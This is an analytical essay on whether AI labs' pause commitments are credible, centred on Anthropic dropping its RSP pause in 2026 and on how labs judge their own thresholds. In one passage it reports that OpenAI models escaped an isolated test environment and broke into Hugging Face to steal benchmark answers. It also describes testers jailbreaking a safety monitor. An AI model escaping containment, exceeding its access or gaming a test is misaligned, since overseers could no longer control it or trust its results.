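The calculation depends on whether A is large enough to change a decision. That is hard to show in an experiment, even one that shows A is above zero. Trager and Vavreck point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011) that Tomz didn't compare the political cost of backing down with the cost of going to war. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any.

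Snyder and Borghard give several reasons to doubt that the risk of public punishment makes a leader's threats credible. Leaders seldom make unambiguous threats, because they want to keep their options open. The public cares more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier. People who worry about national honour will be angry at weakness whether or not there was an explicit threat. Foreign autocrats who receive threats often don't consider whether the leader would be punished at home for backing down. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that didn't want to fight punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

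Leaders who want to escape a commitment also have many ways to do so. According to Snyder and Borghard, they can claim that the opponent's action was not the kind the threat covered, that a concession elsewhere has made action unnecessary, or that a token gesture already carried out the threat. A lab could similarly claim that the model hasn't really crossed the threshold, that a different safeguard makes the required one unnecessary, or that a brief delay counted as the pause.

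The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises in a 2012 article and found little evidence that audience costs decided any of them. In the Cuban missile crisis, he concluded that Khrushchev didn't give much thought to American domestic politics, although Kennedy had announced the blockade on television.

Daryl Press goes further in his 2005 book *Calculating Credibility*, arguing that leaders judge a threat by the other side's current power and interests and largely ignore whether it kept its word in the past. His most striking evidence comes from Berlin, where Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the Western powers to leave between 1958 and 1961 and let each deadline pass. American and British officials still came to take his threats more seriously, because Soviet nuclear forces were growing.

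Defenders of audience costs can reasonably reply that historical cases understate them, because leaders avoid making the threats that would hurt them most to drop. The same selection problem distorts counts of successful ultimata. Surveys, in contrast, overstate audience costs because they ask people to judge a single broken promise without the influence of party loyalties or other news. Backing down probably does hurt leaders, but seldom enough to make them do something they badly want to avoid.

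### The red line in Syria

On 20 August 2012, President Obama told reporters that moving or using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a red line. He said that "would change my calculus" but didn't say what the punishment would be.

The Syrian government crossed the line with small attacks at first. In June 2013 the White House announced that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times, and Obama responded by promising the rebels more military support. On 21 August, rockets filled with sarin hit the suburbs of Damascus. The US government put the number of dead at 1,429.

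Obama prepared missile strikes. The British Parliament voted against taking part, and on 31 August Obama said he had decided to strike but would ask Congress first. Congress looked likely to refuse. On 9 September Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and five days later the United States and Russia agreed on terms. By the following summer Syria had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

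The same calculation applies if a strike takes the place of the pause. C was the risk of being drawn into another war in the Middle East. p was close to 1, because almost everybody could see that Syria had crossed the line. Videos of the victims appeared within hours, and UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin in September. But A was small, at least at home, because few voters wanted Obama to do what he had implied he would. Just before the Russian proposal, a Pew poll found that 28 percent of Americans favoured strikes and 63 percent opposed them. Shortly after it, 67 percent approved of Obama's decision to hold off and try diplomacy.

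He also backed out in two of the ways Snyder and Borghard list, by deferring to someone else's judgment and by accepting a concession instead of imposing the punishment.

The criticism came mostly from specialists and allies. French forces had been ready to strike that weekend. Leon Panetta, Obama's defence secretary until early 2013, later wrote that the episode damaged American credibility. Some critics blame it for Russia's seizure of Crimea six months later, but the evidence for that is weak. Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, when American troops were fighting in Iraq and nobody could doubt President Bush's willingness to use force. Press would say that in both cases Russia looked at the local balance of power and interests.

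This was not obviously a called bluff. Obama gave up the strike, but Syria surrendered most of its stockpile, probably because Syria and Russia thought he might still attack. Syria complied only partially. In April 2017 its air force killed dozens of people with sarin at Khan Sheikhoun, and President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at the base the planes had come from.

A threat can work even if its target only half believes it, because the target may prefer not to find out whether it is real. A lab's commitment to pause has no such target, so it protects the public only if the lab actually pauses.

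### What carries over to companies

We can't infer the size of a lab's penalty from the size of a president's. Nobody knows how to convert 12 points of presidential approval into lost revenue, and a company's audiences are not voters. Most people who use a chatbot have never heard of its maker's safety framework. Anthropic's reversal in February 2026 is a better guide to what a lab loses by backing down than any survey about presidents.

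Some of a lab's audiences also want it to break the promise, because investors lose money during a pause and customers have to wait. Casler and Clark, in *Trade Rage*, found something similar when they studied threats of tariffs instead of war. Americans disapproved of a president who threatened to raise tariffs, but they generally supported backing down, apparently because they didn't want to pay higher prices. For people whom a pause would hurt, A may well be negative.

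The findings about excuses probably apply to labs, since they concern how people judge broken promises in general. If anything, the effect should be stronger for labs, because few outsiders can check a claim that new evaluation results have changed the situation, whereas voters have some idea of what an invasion looks like. The finding that people care more about substance than consistency should also apply. People who think the danger is imaginary won't mind when a lab drops its pause, and those who think it is real would object to the release even if the lab had never promised anything.

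Staff are better placed than most groups to hold a lab to a pause commitment. They are few, know what the company promised, can often tell whether a model has crossed the threshold for a pause, and are expensive to replace. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just fired, and he returned within days. No group of voters can put that much pressure on a president. But those employees were not demanding more caution, and many of them had a financial stake in the company's growth, so staff make a pause commitment harder to break only if enough of them want the pause.

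Press's argument may be the most useful one for a reader assessing a lab's framework. A lab's record of keeping promises is short, and most of it dates from when those promises were easy to keep. How much money the lab is losing, how close its nearest rival is, and how many months of work its safeguards still need are better evidence of what it will do. All three can change considerably between when a lab publishes its framework and when it has to act on it.

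## Calling the bluff: Anthropic drops its pause commitment in February 2026

Anthropic's commitment to pause was in force from 19 September 2023 to 24 February 2026, and the company never paused under it. By the company's own account, no model had required it to pause before it withdrew the commitment. People who follow Anthropic still disagree about whether it broke a promise.

### The 2023 wording

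The commitment appeared in bold on the second page of the first RSP. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for them. It used "scaling" to mean any broad increase in what its models could do, whether from more computing power or better algorithms.

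The policy also explained how a pause would start. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (roughly, the computing power behind its abilities) grew fourfold, and every three months to catch smaller improvements. To keep a model from becoming dangerous between two tests, Anthropic aimed to set the warning threshold a sixfold increase in effective compute below the danger point.

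If a test flagged a model and the security measures for the next ASL were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate the result. If it found the test had been too cautious, it could resume only after writing a better one. If the danger was real, training would stay halted until the security measures were ready. If the model had already passed the danger point, staff would lock down the weights immediately and senior executives would consider deleting them.

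Anthropic said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote on how to measure risk, it also wrote that another company's dangerous language model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's model to be dangerous.

Anthropic's board could change the RSP after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board. In the policy's launch post, Anthropic predicted that "rapid iteration and course correction will almost certainly be necessary". But it wrote in the RSP that it expected mostly incremental changes. It described only one situation that might justify loosening the policy substantially, an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public.

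Version 2.0, in October 2024, broadened that escape clause. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), note that the clause was in a footnote and made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle.

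### How firm staff said it was

Anthropic's public statements emphasized the pause far more than the exits. Its 2023 statement for the British government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP and stressed that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

Some staff defended it fiercely. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between a critic and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. The critic complained that the RSP didn't make clear when the company would pause, or for how long. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the bold sentence, and said the critic evidently hadn't read the document. He added that the security requirements alone could trigger a pause.

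Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees also told him in private, on more than a dozen occasions, that the RSP was binding. By his account, they said they were aiming for security that could withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't achieve it. Habryka had raised the matter because he thought Anthropic had already gone back on an earlier assurance not to advance the state of the art in AI. He says Karnofsky was an exception and had always described the RSP to him as a weaker commitment.

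After the reversal, Hubinger said he had claimed only that the RSP drew clear lines, not that they would never change. His comment can be read that way. But the critic had asked when Anthropic would stop, and Hubinger's answer was inadequate because it left out that the company could change those lines.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report in *TIME*. The table compares the new policy with the original.

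| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a dangerous model | Pause training or delay release | Explain in public why the benefits justify the risk |
| Rivals who take fewer precautions | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | A reason not to bind itself alone |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | To be defined one level ahead, then binding | Mostly recommendations to the whole industry |
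| Targets for safety work | Whatever the next ASL requires | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on |
| Regular publication | Test results, where possible | An overall risk assessment every three to six months |

The main change in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that it separates what Anthropic will do from what the company thinks all developers should do. Its industry-wide recommendations for each capability threshold call for developers to make a strong argument that their models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but says in an appendix that it will delay development in some situations that depend on its rivals.

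Protection against theft by state-backed hackers, which readers of the old policy had taken for a future obligation, is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also dropped a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it had switched on in May 2025.

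The Frontier Safety Roadmap replaced the old requirements as the source of pressure on Anthropic's own teams. It sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One is for Anthropic to find weaknesses in its own systems more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Another is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of sabotage or theft. The goals are public but are not hard commitments, though Anthropic says it will try not to weaken them merely because it failed to meet them.

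The pause commitment was also a way to tell outsiders when the danger had become serious, and Risk Reports replaced it in that role. In each report, Anthropic must cover every public model, plus any internal one that poses significant extra risk, and explain whether the benefits justify going ahead. If its justification relies on the risks that other labs are creating anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report, and Anthropic must describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a model could dramatically speed up AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, kept all these requirements.

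### Who called the bluff

No opponent forced Anthropic to choose between pausing and publicly backing down. Anthropic says its models had come close to some thresholds without clearly passing them, and that it had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It also concedes in the new policy that the situation it fears most, in which a careful lab pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

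Anthropic was approaching the higher safety levels, which Karnofsky thought it could not meet in time without a long pause. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) cites the think tank RAND, which had judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Pausing would therefore now mean losing perhaps several years instead of a few months, and the audience cost of breaking the commitment had not risen to match.

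Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before the commitment was tested, which changes the penalty for backing down. The company announced the reversal itself, so detection was certain, but it chose the timing and supplied the explanation. In the experiments on presidents, a good explanation removed most or all of the public's disapproval.

Karnofsky defends the timing on other grounds. He thinks the last possible moment could have come soon, and that a change made then would have given other labs even more encouragement to drop their own commitments than this change did. He also rejects the idea of waiting and then invoking the escape clause, which its supporters thought would alarm the public. He thinks nobody would have reacted, and that rivals would have learned how easily a lab can set such a policy aside.

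Mowshowitz, a blogger who is otherwise highly critical of the change, agrees that announcing it early was better than silently breaking the rule later. But the early change meant that outsiders never learned whether Anthropic would have followed the rule once a model crossed a threshold without the required safeguards. Williams and Freund think that releasing a model in breach of a commitment still in force would have drawn heavy public scrutiny and possibly action by regulators.

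### Anthropic's reasons

The policy's main argument is that one lab's restraint may achieve little, because the danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do. If a careful lab stopped while the rest kept going, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and denied that the company was making a U-turn.

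Anthropic adds that its thresholds proved hard to apply, that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that no company could put the highest safeguards in place without help. It considered defining the higher ASLs loosely enough to make compliance easy, but decided that this would betray the purpose of the policy. Anthropic deserves credit for that decision, because outsiders would have found it much harder to spot if the company had quietly weakened the policy.

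The collective-action argument is a good argument against pausing alone, but it was just as good in 2023. Anthropic knew then that it had rivals, and wrote that their conduct would not excuse its own. The best reason for treating 2026 differently is that hopes of a wider agreement had faded. The AI safety researcher known as davidad argued that voluntary slowdowns no longer made sense, though they had in 2024, when they might have been first steps towards a deal among many countries. Sam Bowman of Anthropic endorsed this and said the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop.

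Karnofsky, by contrast, says the poor prospects for regulation were not new and the revision was mainly meant to fix design flaws. That explanation fits his view that a lab should never have bound itself to pause alone. He doesn't believe any leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this, and he had been pushing for the change since February 2025.

The two explanations affect how far to trust the next promise. If Anthropic dropped the commitment because circumstances changed, it might have kept it under more favorable conditions. If the commitment was a mistake from the start, outsiders relied for more than two years on a promise the company should never have made.

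Williams and Freund accept the collective-action argument, but argue that if only strong regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning for it harder than it has. Mowshowitz similarly argues that Anthropic's leaders have rarely said in public how bad the situation is or called loudly for the rules they say are missing.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics made several accusations at once, and the evidence for them differs. The most common is that Anthropic broke a promise.

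Karnofsky replies that the company had always said it could revise the RSP. He wants people to judge a change on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. He also disputes that Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked, since this revision took about a year of hard work.

Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, and it published the new text and a list of the differences. But it didn't use either of the exceptions the policy had described. There was no extreme emergency of the kind described in 2023. The 2024 escape clause didn't help either, because it applied only if a rival had crossed a threshold first, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The leading lab is likely to cross first, and Mowshowitz thought in April 2026 that Anthropic was arguably in the lead. He observes that the new policy lets the company cross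 first. Anthropic had to use its general power to amend the policy to get that freedom.

So Anthropic broke no rule that was in force at the time, but it withdrew a promise before the promise fell due. That difference is real, but it is a weaker defense than Karnofsky suggests. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pause commitment lost the same thing either way. If a company's own board can vote to delete a commitment, the commitment binds the company only until the board does so, and Schelling's remark about commitments undone by declaration applies.

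Habryka takes a position that many people on both sides overlook. He calls the old RSP "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. He would like the company to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but not because the RSP required it, since Anthropic would then look like a lab that had been stopped by its own rules and wanted to hold everyone else back. He still thinks people should hold Anthropic to account, because promises mean little if breaking them has no consequences. Mowshowitz agrees, and says that almost none of the critics he has read want Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would.

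### Did it let a false impression stand?

This is the better-supported charge, and people inside the company have conceded much of it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge, asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment, and whether it had told its staff. He argued that the company had used the firmer version of those commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to push for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to hard rules. He suspected, but could not confirm, that the firmer version had also helped win over safety-minded investors.

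Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, answered him point by point. He said no single decision had settled how binding the RSP was, and that the early versions had "huge decision-critical ambiguities". He expected that staff had sometimes used the RSP to brush off critics, but thought Hubinger's comment was a poor example. He said the RSP had definitely played some role in recruitment, though a smaller one than talk of not pushing the frontier. He disagreed about regulation, saying the aim had been to show governments that such commitments could work. He declined to comment on fundraising.

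Thomas conceded more than any official statement did. He wrote that the text of version 1.0, and what many employees said about it in 2023 and 2024, gave "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3.0 does. He said this showed poor judgement and deserved criticism, and he included himself among those who had acted badly. He still thinks the new policy is better.

Thomas's dates strengthen the charge. He says that many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. Anthropic then published two more versions of the old policy, in March and May 2025. Williams and Freund recount that the company was still describing the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The early discussion doesn't show that Anthropic had already decided on the change, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved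 it only very recently. But for about a year, outsiders were relying on a commitment that the person leading the work on it wanted to remove.

It was also the second such disappointment. Ruben Bloom, a colleague of Habryka's at LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that he could worry less because the company was committed to not pushing the frontier. When that assurance lapsed, the RSP replaced it as the reason to trust the company. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic may never have strictly promised to stay behind the frontier, but he blames it for not correcting people it knew were basing career decisions on that belief.

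Nobody has shown that Anthropic set out to deceive anyone. Habryka's conversations were private, and the employees may have believed what they told him. The benefit to the company was the same either way, and Thomas's answer about recruitment confirms that it received at least some of the early benefits of such a promise.

### Is the new policy worse?

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 and then warmed to it. They describe three options Anthropic had. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer something else. They prefer the third option because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

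They also value the Risk Reports, especially for covering models the public can't yet use. A lab can do dangerous things with a model before releasing it, and no other leading company was publishing a structured account of why it thought going ahead was safe.

But they also identify an easily missed change in the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began from strong future safeguards and might lower them if rivals didn't match them. Now it begins from weaker ones and will strengthen them only if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Evidence about rivals will be missing or disputed most of the time, and in those cases Anthropic will now carry on by default, whereas the old policy defaulted to caution.

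They think Anthropic could have bound itself more tightly without giving up much, for example by promising minimum staffing for its safety goals or by requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. The company now writes its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

The remaining disagreement is about incentives. Karnofsky admits that staff have debated whether the Roadmap will motivate them as much as the old commitments did. He thinks it might motivate them more, because people run faster when trying to beat a personal best than a world record they know they can't reach. Mowshowitz thinks it will motivate them less. He expects Anthropic to put too little into safeguards without the prospect of having to stop, and he doesn't think the embarrassment of falling short of a list of aspirations will make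 up the difference.

The ASL-3 work supports Karnofsky on one point, since it shows that Anthropic can meet a demanding target it thinks is within reach. But it also supports Mowshowitz on another. Anthropic met that target when missing it could still have meant a pause, so the success can't show what the company will do without that penalty.

Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on public reporting but worried about what he called "frog-boiling." Under the old policy, a model reaching a certain capability was supposed to make everyone stop and look. If Anthropic only describes the danger every few months, the danger could rise a little each time without any one report causing alarm. On the whole, the new policy gives outsiders more information but less protection, and is an improvement only for those who, like Williams and Freund, thought the protection was mostly imaginary.

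### What the reversal cost Anthropic

Early press coverage was critical. *The Wall Street Journal* wrote that Anthropic had dialled back its safety commitments, and Semafor reported that it had dropped its pledge. According to Mowshowitz, almost all mainstream coverage described the company as abandoning or walking back its core promises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that has long criticised the industry, said Anthropic was shedding a "veneer of safety".

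The dispute with the Pentagon, however, probably reduced the damage from the reversal, though nobody can tell by how much. Anthropic published version 3.0 on the same day that Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, and within the week the company was in the news for refusing to give in. Even Mowshowitz credits the company for refusing, and says he has more hope for a lab that takes a stand now than for one that promises to take one later.

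Hubinger had once predicted a substantial chance that the RSP would at some point force Anthropic to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026 the market's probability was about 0 percent. This is weaker evidence of lost trust than it looks, because a commitment the company has already deleted can't force it to pause. The market price in January 2026, when the old rule was still in force, would be better evidence of whether people had believed the commitment.

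Anthropic's staff did not revolt as OpenAI's had in 2023. The best-known departure was that of the researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of caring more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. His complaint was about the race as a whole. The dropped commitment may have contributed to it, but he resigned more than six months after the change. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to AI risk then jumped, helped by calls for a slowdown from the heads of leading AI companies.

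City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic responded to Coxon by defending its record, pointing to its model testing and to the RSP, which the newspaper described as setting out when to slow development. The current RSP calls for slowing only in a few situations that depend on rivals. Seven months after the reversal, the policy was still useful to Anthropic as a sign of restraint, and at least one newspaper still described it much as it would have described the old one.

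Investors showed no sign of objecting to the dropped pause commitment. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. This was the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's value at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. The policy change is unlikely to have caused that fall, because it had been public for nine months.

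The prospectus suggests that Anthropic saw caring about safety as a greater danger to its business than seeming not to care. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company told investors its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Its fight with the Pentagon had already shown that this risk was real.

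Anthropic also remained the most highly rated lab. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that it came first in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index with a C+, leading in five of the six categories. The institute did recommend reversing "the backsliding on pause commitments." But graders compare labs with each other, so a company that lowers its standards can keep its lead if the other labs' standards are even lower.

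The effect on those other labs may matter more than any harm to Anthropic itself. Many had modelled their frameworks on the RSP, and Williams and Freund feared that some would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding anything like the Risk Reports. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warned of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every lab a reason to loosen its commitments further. It would be difficult to prove that a particular lab followed Anthropic's example, because several frameworks, including Google DeepMind's, had left room for discretion from the beginning.

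Anthropic's reputation suffered most among its former allies. On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." CAIS's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), presented the statement as a challenge to the company's safety branding. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' charges, including that Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February.

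More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They included the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute has warned about AI for two decades. On the day of the IPO, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds better AI. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

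The number of signatures is a poor measure of the audience cost. Guillaume Verdon also signed, but he founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, so the loss of a pause commitment is unlikely to have disappointed him. Other signatories had distrusted the company for years. The pause was also only one of several grievances, and the statement is unfair to say that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges", because Anthropic announced the February change in a public post and explained it at length.

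In Nolan's article, a spokesperson answered the company's critics in general terms, saying that Anthropic had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. By then Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees and was worth at least $1 trillion, so any harm from the reversal had not held it back.

The reversal made it harder for Anthropic to promise anything else. When Thomas wrote that the company was now "committed" to reporting on the risks of its internal models, Habryka objected to the word and suggested "intending" instead. He said that if Anthropic failed to publish such a report, it would tell anyone who complained that the new policy had never been a commitment. Mowshowitz now reads everything in the RSP as a statement of intent, and has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever carries out a long and costly pause.

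## Judging claims that a threshold is not crossed or a safeguard is sufficient

On 23 July 1914, less than a month after a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia ten demands and gave it 48 hours to accept them all. Serbia replied minutes before the deadline. It agreed to dissolve a nationalist society and conceded several other points, many of them with conditions. For example, it would dismiss officers who had acted against Austria-Hungary only after a judicial inquiry had proved their guilt. It refused one demand outright, that Austro-Hungarian officials help investigate the plot on Serbian soil, saying this would violate its constitution.

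That refusal mattered more than the number of accepted demands suggests. Members of Serbia's army had helped the assassins, and Austria-Hungary had no way to check whether Serbia was keeping its other promises without its own officials in the inquiry. The historian Christopher Clark calls the reply a "highly perfumed rejection" in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012).

Many people at the time saw Serbia's reply as a near-surrender. Kaiser Wilhelm II, Austria-Hungary's ally, wrote after reading it that every reason for war had gone. Leaders in Vienna had drafted the demands expecting Serbia to refuse, so they rejected the reply the same evening and declared war on 28 July. They carried out their threat but still lost standing, because they looked like the aggressor. Serbia won sympathy and kept control of the investigation, but it did not escape the war.

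A lab can treat its own framework in much the same way. It accepts that a model past the capability threshold needs the required safeguards, but decides for itself whether the model is past the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Austria-Hungary could reject Serbia's answer, but under a voluntary framework the lab both sets the demands and decides whether its own answer is acceptable. This also makes a broken promise harder to detect, which lowers the expected penalty for breaking it.

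### From fixed tests to an overall argument

The first RSP set some of its tests in advance. One would have put a model at ASL-3 if it succeeded in half of its attempts at a listed set of tasks meant to show early signs of autonomy. Anyone with the results could have applied that rule.

In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, Anthropic defined each threshold by what a model could do in the world and asked staff to argue from all the evidence whether a model could do it. That evidence could include test scores, estimates of how much more a determined user could get out of the model, and forecasts of how soon it might improve. Anthropic borrowed the approach from safety cases, the structured arguments that operators of hazardous plants make to regulators. If staff could not show that a model was below a threshold, the company would treat the model as having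 crossed it.

There was a good reason for the change, since models improve so quickly that a test written one year may be too easy the next. But it replaced a score that outsiders could check against a limit with an argument that someone has to judge, and the people who judge it work for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, specialist teams write a report on the model's capabilities, an internal team criticises it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide.

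Version 3.0 relies even more on argument. In it, Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks third parties should eventually do the judging. It is hard to imagine a single test for the new automated research threshold, which is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

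### Where the reservations enter

A lab first uses its discretion when it chooses what to measure and what result would worry it. In one of Anthropic's tests, experts with PhDs try to write out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders count up to 18 critical failures in each plan. Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 failures among people using the model would be an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6 it lowered that limit to 1.8, explaining that the new number better matched the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory. The result was 6.6, so the model would have passed under either limit. But if users of a later model average three failures, that would be a warning sign only under the old limit.

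A lab can also set no threshold for a danger. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100 percent on one standard set of hacking challenges, and none of Anthropic's current cyber tests were still useful for measuring its abilities. These results did not trigger any ASL because the RSP had no formal threshold for cyberattacks.

Even dramatic evidence can leave it unclear whether a model meets a threshold's definition. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. In its framework, OpenAI had promised to halt development if a model reached the highest level, Critical. One way to reach that level was to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean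 the company has ...* (2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached Critical. But he also thought OpenAI could argue otherwise, because the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones used in the break-in might not have been severe enough.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had reached Critical, saying it was conducting a review. According to Fortune (2026), less than a month after the break-in became public, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached that level.

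A lab may also say it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and apply the safeguards without conceding that it has. Anthropic did this when it switched on its ASL-3 protections in 2025. OpenAI did it with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity, the level below Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the company's warning marks on all three of its cyber tests. For example, it solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. But Irregular, an outside security firm, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks.

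Treating the model as High on this evidence was cautious, and OpenAI could do so without pausing because it had spent months preparing safeguards against misuse. A lab without safeguards ready would have to pause if it admitted the same doubt, so it has a much stronger incentive to conclude that its model has not crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids the company to deploy a model it rates High in capability until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks, but it sets no number for what counts as sufficient. For GPT-5.3-Codex, hired testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past the monitor that screens conversations for dangerous hacking requests. They found six jailbreaks that worked on all six sample requests and 14 more that worked on at least four. The UK's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to build a jailbreak that succeeded on 78 percent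 of a set of forbidden requests, given up to 200 tries at each.

OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient anyway. It argued that new jailbreaks would be hard to find, that it could still detect and ban people who used them, and that it would fix the ones testers reported. The point about bans is reasonable, because the monitor is only one layer of the defence. The claim that jailbreaks are hard to find is less convincing, because government testers needed only ten hours to find one, though few attackers have their skills. A reader can't say OpenAI broke its rule, because almost any result short of disaster could count as sufficient.

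Slightly generous judgments at each step add up. Suppose a model is past the threshold without adequate safeguards, and the lab will notice unless it errs in its own favour in at least one of these four steps. If the chance of such an error is one in five at each step, and the errors are independent, the chance that the lab makes none is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. The lab misses the problem about 59 percent of the time, even though no single decision looked outrageous. In practice the errors probably aren't independent, since the same deadline and the same managers influence all four steps.

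### Pressure and the grey zone

Karnofsky has said that before the February 2026 revision, people inside Anthropic knew that declaring a model past one of the higher thresholds could badly damage the company, because the RSP would then require a pause or a slowdown. He thought the public would gain little from it. He felt enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

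He doesn't think Anthropic ever gave in to this pressure and made an unreasonable call. He advised the officer who shared in those decisions, so that part of his testimony deserves somewhat less weight. His account of the pressure is more persuasive because it embarrasses the company, though it also supported his case for dropping the old commitments. The pressure can operate without anyone lying, because people who would all lose from a particular conclusion tend to question the evidence for it more closely.

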